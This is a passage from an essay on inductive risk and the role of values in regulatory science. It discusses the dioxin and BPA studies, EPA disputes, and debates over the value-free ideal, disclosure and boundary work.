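Jeffrey's main example was a batch of polio vaccine. Suppose a laboratory puts the chance that the batch contains live virus at 1%. A doctor wants to inoculate children with it, and a vet wants to inoculate monkeys. If the doctor thinks infecting a child would be 999 times worse than throwing away a good batch, the cut-off is 0.1%, so the doctor rejects the vaccine. If the vet thinks infecting a monkey would be nine times worse, the cut-off is 10%, so the vet uses it. A laboratory that announced "safe" or "unsafe" would give one of them the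 wrong advice. Applying the strictest standard would not help, because the vet would then throw away good vaccine. If the laboratory reports the 1% figure, both can decide for themselves. Jeffrey thought the problem was worse for scientific laws, which people use in so many different decisions that no single figure could represent how bad a mistake would be.

Regulators also make several decisions about the same hazard. Ashford (1988), in *Science and Values in the Regulatory Process*, counts warning people about a risk, controlling it and compensating for the harm as parts of regulation, and asks how much evidence should trigger action. The amount can differ for each. A false warning usually does less harm than a mistaken ban, so if the probability that a solvent is hazardous is 0.3, an agency might reasonably warn workers about it without banning it. An agency given only a verdict of "hazard"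 or "no hazard" could not apply a different threshold to each decision.

Rudner had anticipated Jeffrey's reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 1% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 1%, and must have judged the evidence for that sufficient. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept any hypotheses, including those about probabilities. But he called Rudner's objection one of the weightiest against his view. He also admitted that his view presupposed a satisfactory theory of how evidence determines probability, and that physics books state Maxwell's equations as laws without attaching a probability to them. He wrote that these difficulties might defeat his own account but could not make Rudner's correct.

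Uncertainty about a probability is less of a problem than Rudner suggested. If an assessor thinks 10% and 50% are equally likely to be the right figure, the figure to use in a decision is 30%. MacGillivray (2019), in *Null Hypothesis Testing ≠ Scientific Inference*, uses this kind of reasoning to defend Jeffrey. He adds that assessors can convey how firm a probability is by saying how much they expect new data to change it. But this averaging still requires someone to arrive at the 10% and 50% figures first.

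Advisers also have to express their probabilities in terms officials can use. *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* (Steele 2012) revives Rudner's conclusion on this ground. Suppose an agency's form offers only "low", "medium" and "high", and an adviser's estimate falls on the border between low and medium. Either answer will mislead someone, so the adviser has a reason to ask which error would do more harm. A form with a space for a number would remove that particular choice.

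### Accepting a claim without counting its social costs

Isaac Levi, another American philosopher, kept the premise that Jeffrey gave up. In *Must the scientist make value judgements?* (1984), a reprint of a 1960 paper, he argued that scientists can and should accept hypotheses while remaining neutral about values. According to Seidenfeld's *A retrospective on Isaac Levi*, Levi agreed that scientists have to weigh one kind of error against another, but thought they could do it with purely scientific values. A scientist has to balance the desire for informative answers against the desire to avoid false ones.

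Levi's 1967 book *Gambling with Truth* made this into a rule. The scientist lists the possible answers to a question, gives each a probability, and chooses a level of boldness between 0 and 1. With k answers and boldness b, the scientist rejects every answer whose probability is below b/k and accepts that one of the others is true. Suppose a toxicologist gives "no effect" a probability of 10%, "a weak effect" 30% and "a strong effect" 60%. With boldness 1, the threshold is one third, so the toxicologist accepts that the effect is strong. With boldness 0.5, the threshold is one sixth, and the toxicologist accepts only that there is some effect. With boldness 0, the toxicologist suspends judgment. The toxicologist chooses a level of boldness by deciding how much risk of error to accept in exchange for a more definite answer, without considering the welfare of children or factory owners.

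Levi's rule shows that a scientist can accept hypotheses consistently without making the ethical judgment in Rudner's fourth premise. It is harder to see why a government toxicologist should choose a level of boldness without considering how the agency will use the answer, since reporting "a strong effect" rather than "some effect" may lead to different regulations. Levi distinguished between accepting a claim as true and acting on it, so a regulator could ignore the toxicologist's conclusion and go back to the probabilities, which in practice would mean following Jeffrey's advice. But in Levi's later theory, as Seidenfeld describes it, people treat their full beliefs as certain when they make practical decisions too. A regulator who adopted the toxicologist's belief would then stop considering the chance that it was false, however harmful the error might be.

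### Three readings of the same rat livers

Jeffrey and Levi concentrated on the end of an inquiry, when someone has to draw a conclusion from the evidence. Douglas argued that scientists take inductive risks much earlier, when they choose a method, record the data and interpret them. Regulators never see many of these choices, so they cannot weigh the consequences of error themselves. Her main example is dioxin, a toxic industrial by-product.

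In 1978 the toxicologist Richard Kociba and his colleagues at Dow Chemical published the first long-term cancer study of dioxin. They gave rats 1, 10 or 100 nanograms (billionths of a gram) per kilogram of body weight every day for two years, with 50 females at each dose, and compared them with undosed rats. Pathologists then examined microscope slides of liver tissue for tumours. The study became central to dioxin regulation, and other pathologists later reread the original slides of the females' livers. Robert Squire reread them in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). In 1990 a private company assembled seven pathologists to reread them for the paper industry, whose mills released dioxin when they bleached pulp with chlorine.

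The counts changed considerably. According to a draft assessment by the EPA (2003), Kociba found hyperplastic nodules, a type of abnormal growth in the liver, in 18 of the 50 females on the middle dose. Douglas's account of the debate after the 1990 reading gives 9 livers with confirmed cancer at that dose, 1 at the lowest dose and 2 among the undosed rats. Part of the fall probably came from a new scheme for classifying abnormalities in rat livers, which toxicologists had adopted in the mid-1980s. Even with the new scheme, the seven pathologists could not agree on many slides, so they voted, and they called it a consensus when at least four agreed.

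A pathologist who classifies every doubtful growth as harmless will raise fewer false alarms than one who classifies them all as malignant, but may miss more real tumours. The EPA notes that the lowest dose with a detectable effect was 10 nanograms in all three readings, but the choice still affects regulation. On a linear model, half as many tumours means roughly half the estimated risk at every lower dose, so a regulator who keeps the tolerable risk fixed will allow about twice the exposure. Maine relaxed its dioxin rule after the 1990 reading.

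The industry that commissioned the 1990 reading benefited from it. That is a good reason to check the reading, but it does not show that the pathologists were wrong. They also had more refined criteria than Kociba's team.

One remedy is to hide from pathologists which rats received which dose. Pathologists who are reluctant to call a growth malignant will then be equally reluctant with dosed and undosed rats, so much of the error will cancel out in the comparison. Douglas supports this practice, but it could not work fully here because the two higher doses had visibly poisoned the liver. The pathologists could recognise those slides, which also contained most of the doubtful growths, so they could foresee that a reluctant reading would make dioxin look safer.

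The poisoning also complicated the question of whether dioxin has a safe dose. Every liver with cancer showed signs of poisoning at the highest dose, as did 8 of the 9 at the middle dose. Livers from undosed rats and rats on the lowest dose showed none. Some toxicologists inferred that dioxin had killed liver cells and that the tumours arose as the liver rapidly replaced them. Poisoning of this kind normally occurs only above a threshold dose, so the tumours would too. Critics could answer that dioxin also promotes tumours in other organs, and that the poisoning might accompany the liver tumours without causing them.

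They could also point out that if the lowest dose gave cancer to an extra 1% of rats, about 60% of experiments with 50 rats would have no extra cases. Countries that assumed a threshold set acceptable levels of dioxin about 100 times higher than countries, such as the United States, that extrapolated down to zero.

Douglas concludes that scientists should weigh the consequences of error wherever they can foresee them. She argues that excusing them from this would imply that they are not morally responsible for what they do as scientists. But she says they need not consider social consequences when they have almost no chance of being wrong, or when a mistake would affect nobody outside their field, as in some research on beams of atoms.

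Her case shows that how a pathologist classifies a growth under the microscope can change a regulation, and that the evidence sometimes does not settle the classification. It does not show that the pathologist has to choose between "harmless" and "malignant", because he or she could report "nine tumours and nine growths that we could not classify".

### Hedged claims and careful interpretation

In 2013, the philosopher Gregor Betz used reports of this kind to defend the value-free ideal in general. Scientists can qualify a claim until it is no longer in serious doubt, by giving a range instead of a single figure or by stating a condition, such as "if the risk is proportional to the dose". Betz also had a political reason for keeping moral assumptions out of findings. According to Dressel, Betz thought that people rely on science to run their own lives and would lose some of their freedom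 if scientists' moral views shaped the results.

Hedging works well for many findings. AISI's statement that Claude Mythos Preview completed the simulated attack in 3 of 10 attempts is beyond serious doubt, however bad anyone thinks an error would be. But heavily hedged claims can be too vague to help. Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019), in *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values*, point out that reliability trades off against relevance, because a more cautious claim is usually less informative.

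The dioxin counts show how hedging can make a result less useful to a regulator. If 1 of 50 rats has a tumour, the 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate runs from 0.05% to about 11%. A regulator could hardly use so wide a range to choose between a threshold and a linear dose-response model. At 99% confidence, the upper limit rises to about 14%. A scientist can publish both intervals and let the reader choose, but a regulator who wants a narrower range has to accept a greater chance of error.

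Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, accepts that policy values may influence the judgments that go into a statistical risk assessment, but denies that they must also influence how we judge whether the evidence supports the assessment. She thinks people who disagree have been misled by misuses of statistical tests. She proposes rules for working out what a result does and does not show about the size of a risk, and applies them to a dispute at the EPA over formaldehyde.

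A common mistake is to treat "no significant increase" as "no risk". A later study of dioxin by the US National Toxicology Program shows why this is wrong. NTP's *Target Organs and Levels of Evidence for TR-521* lists two kinds of liver tumour in female rats. At 100 nanograms per kilogram, 25 of 53 rats had one kind and 13 had the other. At 10 nanograms, none of the 53 rats had either. Whatever the reader's interests, this result does not establish that 10 nanograms is safe. At 95% confidence, it rules out a tumour rate above about 5.5%, but not a rate of 1%.

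Mayo's distinction can therefore be used to identify many bad arguments on both sides of a regulatory dispute. But it does not solve the problem Douglas raised, because statistical rules of this kind start from a count of tumours, and the pathologists disagreed about the count.

MacGillivray thinks the whole debate relies too heavily on hypothesis testing. Risk assessors, he argues, mainly estimate quantities. They ask how much cancer a given dose causes and how uncertain the answer is, and seldom need to declare whether dioxin is dangerous. In keeping with the value-free ideal, he wants assessors to weigh evidence and choose models solely to describe reality. Values should then enter a formal decision analysis, which sets out the options, their likely consequences and how much each consequence matters.

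Keeping the estimate separate from the cut-off prevents an error that neither Rudner nor Douglas deals with. If a cautious assessor raises an estimate from 0.3 to 0.5 without saying so, and the manager who receives it has already lowered the cut-off out of caution, the same concern counts twice and the manager has no way of knowing.

MacGillivray also objects that philosophers oversimplify regulation by assuming that too much costs industry money and too little harms public health. A stricter limit may raise some people's property values and lower other people's incomes, both of which can affect health, and a pathologist at a microscope cannot work out all these effects. In many agencies, default assumptions already settle the choices that Douglas wants scientists to weigh. MacGillivray concedes that this moves the responsibility for weighing errors to the institutions that write the defaults,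 which he thinks are better equipped for it than individual analysts.

### Whether ranges remove the problem or move it

MacGillivray answers Douglas's point about early choices by arguing that scientists can use several models, vary the uncertain quantities and pass the whole range of results to the decision analysis, instead of committing to one model or one set of numbers. In the dioxin case, an assessor could calculate the risk from each reading of the slides, with and without a threshold.

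An ordinary confidence interval covers only part of the uncertainty. If 18 of 50 rats have growths that count, the interval for the underlying rate is 23% to 51%. If 9 do, it is 9% to 31%. Each interval allows for chance differences between groups of rats, but not for disagreement about which growths on the slides count. Reporting both intervals, and explaining that the categories changed, gives a regulator much more information than either interval alone.

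Hicks and colleagues reply that someone still has to decide which models to include and how many. For example, the assessor must decide whether to keep Kociba's reading, although its categories are out of date, and whether to include a model in which low doses protect against cancer, as the petitioners to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission believed they do. Leaving out a model that turns out to be right makes the range too narrow, while including every conceivable model makes it useless. Analysts also have to choose definitions, methods of analysis and when to stop. Hicks and colleagues value formal methods but deny that any formula settles all these choices. MacGillivray himself accepts that analysts can rarely describe every source of uncertainty formally.

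Averaging the models does not avoid the choice either. In the radiation example, the linear model predicted 5 extra cancers per 10,000 people at a dose of 10 mSv, and the threshold model predicted none. An assessor who gives the linear model a weight of 90% will report 4.5 extra cancers, and one who gives it 50% will report 2.5. If the evidence determines the weights, the assessor doesn't need to make an ethical judgment. But at very low doses, as Weinberg argued, direct evidence runs out. The assessor may then set the weights using theory, a convention or a view about which error is worse, and a reader who sees only the average cannot tell which.

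Reporting probabilities and ranges therefore makes the problem smaller, but moves part of it into the choice of models and categories. A pathologist who reports doubtful growths separately no longer has to decide for the regulator how to classify them, and an assessor who publishes the results of both models lets readers choose between them. The assessor cannot avoid the remaining choices, because a report has to include some models and omit others.

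It does not follow that social values must decide the remaining choices. Uygun-Tunc and Tunc (2025), in *Does inductive risk make the value-free ideal of science untenable?*, argue that the argument from inductive risk adds nothing to the familiar point that scientific knowledge is fallible. Scientists can reasonably disagree because the evidence is incomplete, and they can resolve this over time with more evidence and shared epistemic standards. Bringing in social values would make agreement harder, since people disagree more about those. They also distinguish a result in a single experiment, which a significance test can establish, from a scientific claim such as "smoking causes cancer", which researchers accept only after several methods have ruled out the alternatives.

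This is a strong reply for research that can wait, but regulators usually have to decide sooner. Uygun-Tunc and Tunc allow that a narrower version of the argument may have some force in policy advice and in science done quickly, and safety testing for a regulator often involves both. A pathologist who has to classify a slide this month cannot rely on a consensus that may form in ten years. The pathologist can follow the field's convention without thinking about its consequences, but the convention will still produce some balance of false alarms and misses.

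Dressel's conclusion fits this evidence best. The argument shows that a scientist sometimes ought to give weight to social consequences. It does not show that an ideal scientist is forced to use ethical values, because such a scientist could always give those consequences no weight. This conclusion is weaker than Rudner's and applies only when the uncertainty is substantial, the scientist cannot leave the choice open, and a mistake could harm people outside science.

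### What an official may change

The argument gives politicians a say in the cut-off but not in p, because in the formula, how bad each kind of error would be affects only the cut-off. An elected official who thinks that false alarms are ruining an industry may have good grounds for raising the cut-off from 0.10 to 0.75. A product with a 30% chance of being hazardous will then stay on sale, and the official can defend that decision in public. If the official instead asks the scientists to report 5%, he or she is asking them to misdescribe their evidence, which is a separate matter from how much evidence is enough. Douglas, who gives values a larger role than most of her opponents do, insists that "I want X to be true, therefore X is true" is still a bad argument.

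Cases are harder when p itself depends on an earlier choice, such as how to classify doubtful growths. The official may correctly say that the choice affects the public and that nobody elected the pathologists. Rudner's own remedy helps here. He thought that scientists become more objective by stating precisely which value judgments they have made, and that judgments made "intuitively, unconsciously, haphazardly" leave part of the scientific method out of control. A classification rule published in advance, like a default assumption, meets his demand even if it makes one kind of error more likely.

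If an official waited for the pathologists' vote and then asked for four clear tumours to be removed from the count, the argument from inductive risk would not justify the request, because those slides were not in doubt.

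## Which values may enter the science and who chooses them

Suppose a university toxicologist reads doubtful data cautiously to protect public health, while a company toxicologist designs a study to favour the company's product. A defender of the value-free ideal can object to both. Anyone who thinks values are sometimes unavoidable in weighing evidence, and who accepts the university toxicologist's caution, has to explain what is wrong with the company's study. In *The new demarcation problem*, Holman and Wilholt (2022) named this task after the older problem of telling science from pseudoscience.

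Values in science raise two worries. They may distort a finding, or scientists may impose their own values on everyone who relies on the finding, even if it is sound. De Melo-Martín (2024), in *Concerns about Contextual Values in Science and the Legitimate/Illegitimate Distinction*, argues that these worries need different remedies. Whether a value distorts a finding depends on how scientists use it, since a researcher can misrepresent data to promote equality as well as to make a profit. Whether scientists are imposing a value depends on who chose it. Wagner (2022), in *No One Solution to the “New Demarcation Problem”*, also thinks philosophers should split up the problem rather than look for a single test of which values are legitimate.

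The most direct rule would admit good values and keep out bad ones. The philosopher Janet Kourany, for example, thinks science should reflect values that people reach through ethical reasoning. But people who reason carefully still disagree about values. In 2001 a dispute broke out over the Klamath Project, which irrigates farms with water from a lake where two endangered species of fish live. The US Fish and Wildlife Service called for all deliveries from the lake to stop. The National Research Council found no sound scientific basis for the water levels the service wanted. The service gave priority to the fish, as the Endangered Species Act required, and the council did not. De Melo-Martín argues that if both assessments were scientifically sound, neither contained an illegitimate value.

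Most other proposals therefore concern how scientists may use values, or who should choose them. To see how they differ, suppose a government testing body reports a danger whenever it puts the probability of serious harm above 10%. The responsible minister thinks false alarms are hurting industry and asks the body to wait until the probability passes 75%. The body puts the risk from the next product at 30%, so it would report a danger under the old standard but not the new one.

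### Direct and indirect roles

Heather Douglas's rule depends on whether a value plays an indirect role, helping to decide how much evidence is enough, or a direct role, serving as a reason to believe the claim, as evidence does. A toxicologist who demands less proof before calling a pesticide dangerous, because children eat the crop, uses a value indirectly. The Soviet biologist Trofim Lysenko used one directly. According to *Sisyphean science* (Menon and Stegenga 2023), he rejected Mendelian genetics because he believed a rival theory of inheritance fitted Soviet principles better, with disastrous results for Soviet biology.

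As in the argument from inductive risk, the minister may ask for a 75% standard but not for an estimate below 30%. The testers also may not use the number of people the manufacturer employs as a reason to lower their estimate.

An outside observer, however, may not be able to tell the two roles apart. A minister who only wanted to clear one company's product could make the same request for 75% and give the same reason. Resnik and Elliott (2023) add in *Science, Values, and the New Demarcation Problem* that values can badly bias research without serving as evidence. For example, companies have chosen study designs that served their financial interests and withheld unwelcome results.

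Some industry studies of bisphenol A (BPA), a chemical in plastics that mimics the hormone oestrogen, show how this can happen. The researchers used a strain of rat that is unusually insensitive to oestrogen. In some of the studies they also gave one group of rats DES, a drug with well-known oestrogenic effects, and those rats showed no effect either. The researchers should have concluded that the strain was unsuitable, but they left the DES group out of their publications. The choice of rat was enough to make a reassuring result likely, without anyone having to treat profit as evidence that BPA was safe.

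The philosopher Daniel Steel proposes a tighter rule, under which social values may decide only between options that are equally good scientifically. This rule would exclude the insensitive rats, because a sensitive strain makes a better test. But Resnik and Elliott point out that a company scientist may decide not to measure a chemical's effects on hormones. No experiment can measure everything, so the omission need not conflict with any scientific standard.

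### Fixed conventions

Outsiders can check whether a tester followed a published rule more easily than they can check the tester's motives. The philosopher Torsten Wilholt analysed the BPA studies and concluded that the industry researchers were at fault because they broke a convention. Scientists can rely on each other's work because they share standards, such as the 5% significance level. Another level might have served as well, but once everyone uses the same one, readers know what test a result has passed without knowing the scientist's politics. A researcher who departs from a shared standard has to say so, and the industry researchers did not.

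Stephen John, another philosopher, extends this argument to the public and argues that the standards should be high as well as fixed. Scientists address many audiences at once, and some need more proof than others. If scientists assert only what would satisfy the most demanding audience, everyone else can accept it too.

A high standard for reporting a danger makes silence less informative. If the testing body announces one only when it is more than 75% likely, everyone can take the announcement seriously. But a parent who would avoid the product at 10% learns very little from the body's silence, because the probability might be 2% or 70%.

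A high standard of evidence can also delay a warning that turns out to be right. In June 1988 the climate scientist James Hansen told the US Congress that he had a high degree of confidence that the greenhouse effect was already warming the planet. Elliott (2019), in *Managing value-laden judgements in regulatory science and risk assessment*, recounts that many scientists were not yet comfortable saying this. One feared that a pause in warming over the next ten years could derail policy. Hansen thought the stakes were high enough to justify speaking. His colleagues' stricter standard would have protected the credibility of climate science if he had been wrong, but he was right, so it would have delayed the warning.

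Resnik and Elliott argue that a fixed standard will serve some audiences badly, but a standard that varies by audience will confuse people, because scientists can't explain every adjustment. Confusion is probably the greater danger for a testing body, because many people read its reports without studying the methods. Under a rule of fixed conventions, the minister could propose a new standard but not an exception for one product. The body would have to publish the 75% figure, apply it to everything it tests, and warn readers that "no danger reported" had become a much weaker assurance.

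### Disclosure and its effect on trust

Elliott, a philosopher who works on environmental research, accepts that conventions settle many choices but wants scientists to be open about the rest. They should describe their data, methods and assumptions clearly enough for others to see which values their work supports. On this view, the testing body could adopt the minister's standard if it said who had asked for the change and what it would have reported at 10%. Readers would learn that the product with a 30% probability had received no warning only because the standard had changed.

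Elliott acknowledges that nobody can disclose every judgement. Disclosure also helps less with some choices than with others. A reader who dislikes how researchers analysed their data can reanalyse it, but one who learns that the researchers used an insensitive strain of rat has to pay for a new experiment.

Philosophers also disagree about whether disclosing their values would make people trust scientists more, because they seem honest, or less, because they seem biased. Elliott, McCright and colleagues (2017), in *Values in environmental research*, tested this in two online experiments. In one, 494 Americans read a slide by a fictional scientist, Dr Spence, who concluded either that BPA harms people or that it does not. Some versions of the slide said Spence put economic growth first, some said he put public health first, and some did not mention values. Participants then rated their trust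 in him from 1 to 7. In the other experiment, 482 people read a similar slide in which Spence recommended either stronger or weaker regulation.

| | Change in trust, scientific conclusion | Change in trust, policy recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Spence puts growth first | −0.89 | −1.05 |
| Spence puts health first | −0.46 | −0.27 (not significant) |
| Spence finds harm, or wants stronger regulation | +1.33 | +1.46 |

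The first two rows compare Spence with a scientist who did not mention values, and the last compares him with one who reached the opposite conclusion. Even among participants who put health first themselves, trust fell by 0.92 points when Spence said he did too and then concluded that BPA was harmful. They may have suspected that his hopes had influenced his conclusion. Disclosure did not significantly raise trust in any group. The participants were younger, more educated and more liberal than Americans in general, and some of the groups were small.

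Hicks and Lobato (2022), in *Values disclosures and trust in science*, repeated the experiment. They found no evidence that disclosing values lowers trust or that shared values affect it. But they found evidence that the scientist's conclusion may affect trust, which is consistent with the largest effect in the original experiments.

Some communication researchers are more optimistic. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Sharing stories about personal values builds trust and interest in science* advises scientists to talk about what motivates them. But a story about wanting to help patients does not show which errors a scientist preferred to risk, so it is not the kind of disclosure Elliott has in mind.

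Many people already suspect bias. In a February 2023 survey reported in *Trends in US public confidence in science and opportunities for progress*, 84% of Americans were at least somewhat confident that scientists give the public trustworthy information, but 70% thought that scientists would not publish a finding that went against the interests of the organisation running the study.

A testing body therefore has little reason to expect disclosure to increase trust in it, and only weak evidence that disclosure would reduce trust. The better argument for disclosure is that readers who know the standard can correct for it.

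### Adopting the public's values

Disclosure lets people see a value they reject but gives them no say in choosing it. De Melo-Martín notes that scientists have no special authority in ethics or politics and do not represent the range of values in society. The philosophers Andrew Schroeder, Greg Lusk and Kristen Intemann argue, in different ways, that democratic procedures should guide scientists' value judgements. Proposed procedures include citizen panels, community advisory boards and polls of people who have first discussed the question. Philip Kitcher proposes a more abstract standard, based on what all human beings would endorse in an ideal conversation. No agency can hold that conversation, so someone would have to guess the result.

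Schroeder suggests that scientists should adopt popular values only after "filtering" out objectionable ones, such as racist values, and "laundering" those that rest on false beliefs. Suppose the minister wants the 75% standard because of a report that each false alarm costs industry £1 billion. If the true figure is £10 million, the testing body should ask what standard the minister would want after learning that.

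The strongest argument for the minister's request is democratic. An elected government has a better claim than a panel of toxicologists to decide how many false alarms are worth accepting to avoid one missed danger. The Codex rule that managers should set risk assessment policy reflects the same idea. Critics of value-free science who want scientists to adopt the public's values cannot object merely because the public elected a government that cares more about industry.

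But "the government's values" may be ambiguous. In the Klamath dispute, the Fish and Wildlife Service took its priority from a law that Congress had passed, while the Interior Department, which answers to the president, commissioned the rival assessment. Both Congress and the president had democratic authority. If a statute tells the testing body to err on the side of caution, the minister's request conflicts with what elected legislators have already decided, and the minister should ask them to change the law.

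Elections also cause a practical problem. If each new government resets the standard, the body may call a product dangerous one year and say nothing about it the next, even though the evidence is the same. People who see only the verdict may think the science has changed. Those who voted for the losing party may have good reason to discount the verdict. *Demarcation Problems Old and New* argues that it is rational for some conservatives to reject environmental science that rests on values they do not share.

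*Value-Free Ideal Is an Epistemic Ideal* (Sheykh Rezaee and Bikaraan-Behesht, 2023) describes John's way of limiting this problem. Under his "value-apt ideal", scientists should not justify findings with values that conflict with the audience's. The testing body could use the 75% standard in private advice to the minister, who holds the relevant values. It should not use that standard in a public report without explaining it, because many readers would choose a different one.

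Democratic endorsement does not protect findings from distortion, since a majority may prefer a convenient falsehood. Steel worries that scientists may breach scientific standards while pursuing approved aims. A testing body that follows the public's values therefore still needs something like Douglas's ban on direct roles for values, so that an election can change the 75% but not the 30%.

### Words that describe and evaluate

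The minister could get much the same result without changing the 10% standard, by asking the testing body to count only deaths as "serious harm". If the product is likely to injure people but very unlikely to kill them, the body will have nothing to report. A rule about how much evidence is enough does not cover this request, because the request changes what the evidence has to show.

A "thick" word, such as "cruel", describes and evaluates at once. The American philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that nobody can separate the two parts. He accepted that distinguishing facts from values is useful for some purposes, but denied that every statement is purely one or the other. A purely factual substitute for "cruel" would have to specify which acts the word covers without using it or a synonym, and Putnam thought this could not be done. "Safe" and "harm" raise the same difficulty. A biochemist can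 measure a change in hormone levels, but calling the change a harm implies that it is bad for the person.

Regulators have faced this problem with "endocrine disruptors", chemicals that affect hormones. In the 1990s, as Elliott recounts, the US Environmental Protection Agency defined them as substances that interfere with natural hormones. The European Union and the World Health Organization also required adverse health effects, so a chemical can meet the American definition without meeting the European one. A committee of the US National Academy of Sciences avoided the term because of its "emotional overtones" and wrote of "hormonally active agents" instead.

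The philosopher Anna Alexandrova calls empirical statements that contain such terms "mixed claims". An example is "long commutes reduce well-being", which researchers can test only after deciding what counts as well-being. She thinks scientists should keep making mixed claims, since people need to know about well-being and harm. She recommends that they state the value judgements in their definitions and check whether the conclusion holds under other reasonable definitions. If it doesn't, they should work out the definition with the people the research affects. Under these recommendations, the testing body would have to consult people who might be injured, as well as the minister and the manufacturers, before deciding that only deaths count.

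Menon and Stegenga think that careful labelling can remove some of these disputes. One economist may measure absolute poverty (being unable to afford certain goods) and another relative poverty (falling below a certain point in the income distribution). Their results conflict only if both claim to measure poverty itself. Similarly, the testing body could report expected deaths and expected injuries separately. Labelling works well when people can spell out their definitions. But the body still has to decide which injuries to count, and a law that restricts "harmful" products needs a single definition of the word.

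### Value freedom as an aim

Menon and Stegenga use this kind of repair to defend a new version of the value-free ideal. They grant, for the sake of argument, that value-free science is unattainable and even undesirable. They still think scientists should "act as if science should be value-free", because the attempt brings benefits even if it never fully succeeds, just as disarmament talks can do good even though world peace may be impossible.

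They measure progress by counting "bifurcation points", places in an argument where people with different values would draw incompatible conclusions from the same evidence. They count only values that somebody actually holds. The minister's case has a bifurcation point at 30%, because someone using the 10% standard would report a danger and someone using the 75% standard would not.

Scientists can remove such a point in two ways. They can gather evidence until the probability falls below 10% or rises above 75%, where both standards give the same answer. Or they can report the 30% and leave the verdict to others, as Richard Jeffrey recommended. But tests take time and money, and a heavily hedged report may be too vague to act on. Menon and Stegenga grant that deciding whether to accept these drawbacks is itself a value judgement. However, they defend value freedom only for the step from evidence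 to conclusion, and they can place the decision to run another test outside that step.

Matthew Brown argues in *For Values in Science* that this kind of compromise gives up the ideal, because a value-free ideal can't allow social values any influence on scientific reasoning. Scientists have to weigh certainty against usefulness when they decide how far to hedge, and he thinks social values properly affect this decision. He also repeats Douglas's point that scientists make too many uncertain choices before the final result to defer them all. Elliott argues instead in *Characterizing the Value-Free Ideal* that there are several value-free ideals, because people have defended value freedom for different reasons.

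For a testing body, the practical advice matters more than the label. Brown accepts that hedging and deferring are sometimes best, and Menon and Stegenga accept that the drawbacks are sometimes too great. They differ mainly in that Menon and Stegenga would have the body start by looking for a way to leave the value judgement out, while Brown would start by asking how to make it responsibly.

A dispute at the Environmental Protection Agency shows a limit to what more evidence can settle. In 2015 the agency announced that it would accept a fast laboratory model for identifying chemicals that act like oestrogen. *Inductive Risk and Regulatory Toxicology* (Hicks 2017) describes a check of the model on 55 chemicals that earlier studies had shown to be active. The model clearly detected 38, missed 6 and gave the other 11 low scores that the researchers called inconclusive. Government researchers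 counted those 11 as detected, for a miss rate of 6 out of 55, or 10.9%. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, counted them as missed, which raised the rate to 17 out of 55, or 30.9%.

People disagreed about how weak an effect has to be before regulators can ignore it. Measuring the 11 chemicals more precisely would not settle this, because the scores were low rather than uncertain. Neither count was simply the cautious or the lenient one. The environmental group's count made the model look worse, but a regulator who adopted the government researchers' reading would protect the public more, by treating all 11 chemicals as possible hazards.

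In the minister's case, the body can publish the 30%, unless the law requires it to issue a verdict. With the oestrogen model, the percentage itself depends on a choice about weak effects. The agency can publish both miss rates and explain how it treated the 11 chemicals, but it still has to decide which of them to send for further testing.

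## How the line between science and policy is drawn in practice

Philosophers mostly argue about where the line between a finding and a policy choice should run, while sociologists and legal scholars have studied who draws it and what they gain by where they put it. In December 1996 Carol Browner, head of the EPA, proposed stricter limits on ozone and fine particles in the air, and said the real question was one of judgment, not science. In March 1997 she defended the same proposal by saying it was a question of science, not judgment. *Run Over by American Trucking Part I* (Oren 1999) opens with these two statements. Calling the question one of judgment leaves the decision to an official who may weigh what the public wants, while calling it one of science protects the decision from critics who have no scientific training.

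### Boundary work

In *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science* (1983), the sociologist Thomas Gieryn called this "boundary work". He described how scientists choose which features of science to emphasise so that some other activity falls outside it. They do this to move into another profession's territory, to shut out rivals, or to protect their independence.

A dispute over military secrets shows the third motive. In August 1982 the US Defense Department blocked about 150 of the 626 papers due at a meeting of optical engineers, because scientists from the Soviet bloc would be there. The next month a panel of the National Academy of Sciences argued against such controls. It said that universities did basic research, which had contributed very little to Soviet weapons. The same panel argued that basic research was essential to American technology, including military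 technology, and hinted that the government should fund it better. Gieryn points out that both claims can be true, since basic knowledge may become useful later. But the panel emphasized the distinction between basic and applied research to oppose controls, then played it down to make the case for funding.

Regulators do the same. In the 1970s the EPA wrote down principles for deciding whether a pesticide causes cancer. Jasanoff (1992), in *Science, Politics, and the Renegotiation of Expertise at EPA*, recounts that Velsicol, a manufacturer, asked the agency to submit these principles to the National Academy of Sciences for review. The EPA stressed in reply that they were policy. Yet in its proceedings against two of Velsicol's pesticides, it asked the judge to recognise them as facts. Both labels left the EPA in control, because the academy had no special competence to review policy and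 the company could hardly dispute facts.

The EPA's opponents also used labels. In 1991 the White House budget office declared that extrapolating from test animals to people had no accepted scientific basis, which made the practice look like a policy that other officials could change. Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and law, concludes that scientists, officials and interest groups all use such language to claim the right to interpret the science.

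### An advisory committee at work

Jasanoff's book *The Fifth Branch* (1990) is about the outside scientists who advise American agencies. In her summary of it, *Expertise and Regulatory Science*, she says that advisers and agencies create the boundary between science and policy as they give and take advice, and that it does not exist beforehand. One of her cases is the ozone limit that Browner wanted to replace, which *Procedural Choices in Regulatory Science* (Jasanoff 1993) follows through two reviews.

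In the late 1970s the EPA proposed a limit on ozone in the air to protect public health, and its official science advisers criticised the data and the reasoning. The agency then turned to a separate panel under Carl Shy, a scientist known to favour strict controls. It argued that some matters, including what counts as an "adverse health effect", were policy, and that the official advisers had no right to review them. The oil industry sued. The court called the failure to consult the advisers fully a serious oversight but let the limit stand.

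The EPA changed its procedure for the next review. Its clean-air advisers met the staff at least twice, once to discuss a summary of the science and once to discuss the staff's reasons for a proposed limit. The agency also stopped telling the advisers to keep to science, and they discussed how to define an adverse health effect and how to estimate risk. The committee eventually backed several disputed decisions, including the approach to risk assessment that had troubled the earlier advisers. Jasanoff attributes much of this support to discussion, though she notes that the EPA had also improved its methods in the meantime.

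She contrasts this with the case of Alar, a chemical that regulates plant growth. The EPA's staff finished an assessment that found a significant cancer risk, then presented it to a panel that acted as a judge. The panel rejected every animal study the staff had relied on, so the EPA asked the manufacturer for more tests. When those tests appeared to confirm the danger, the agency got much of the blame, and environmental groups suspected the panel of siding with industry.

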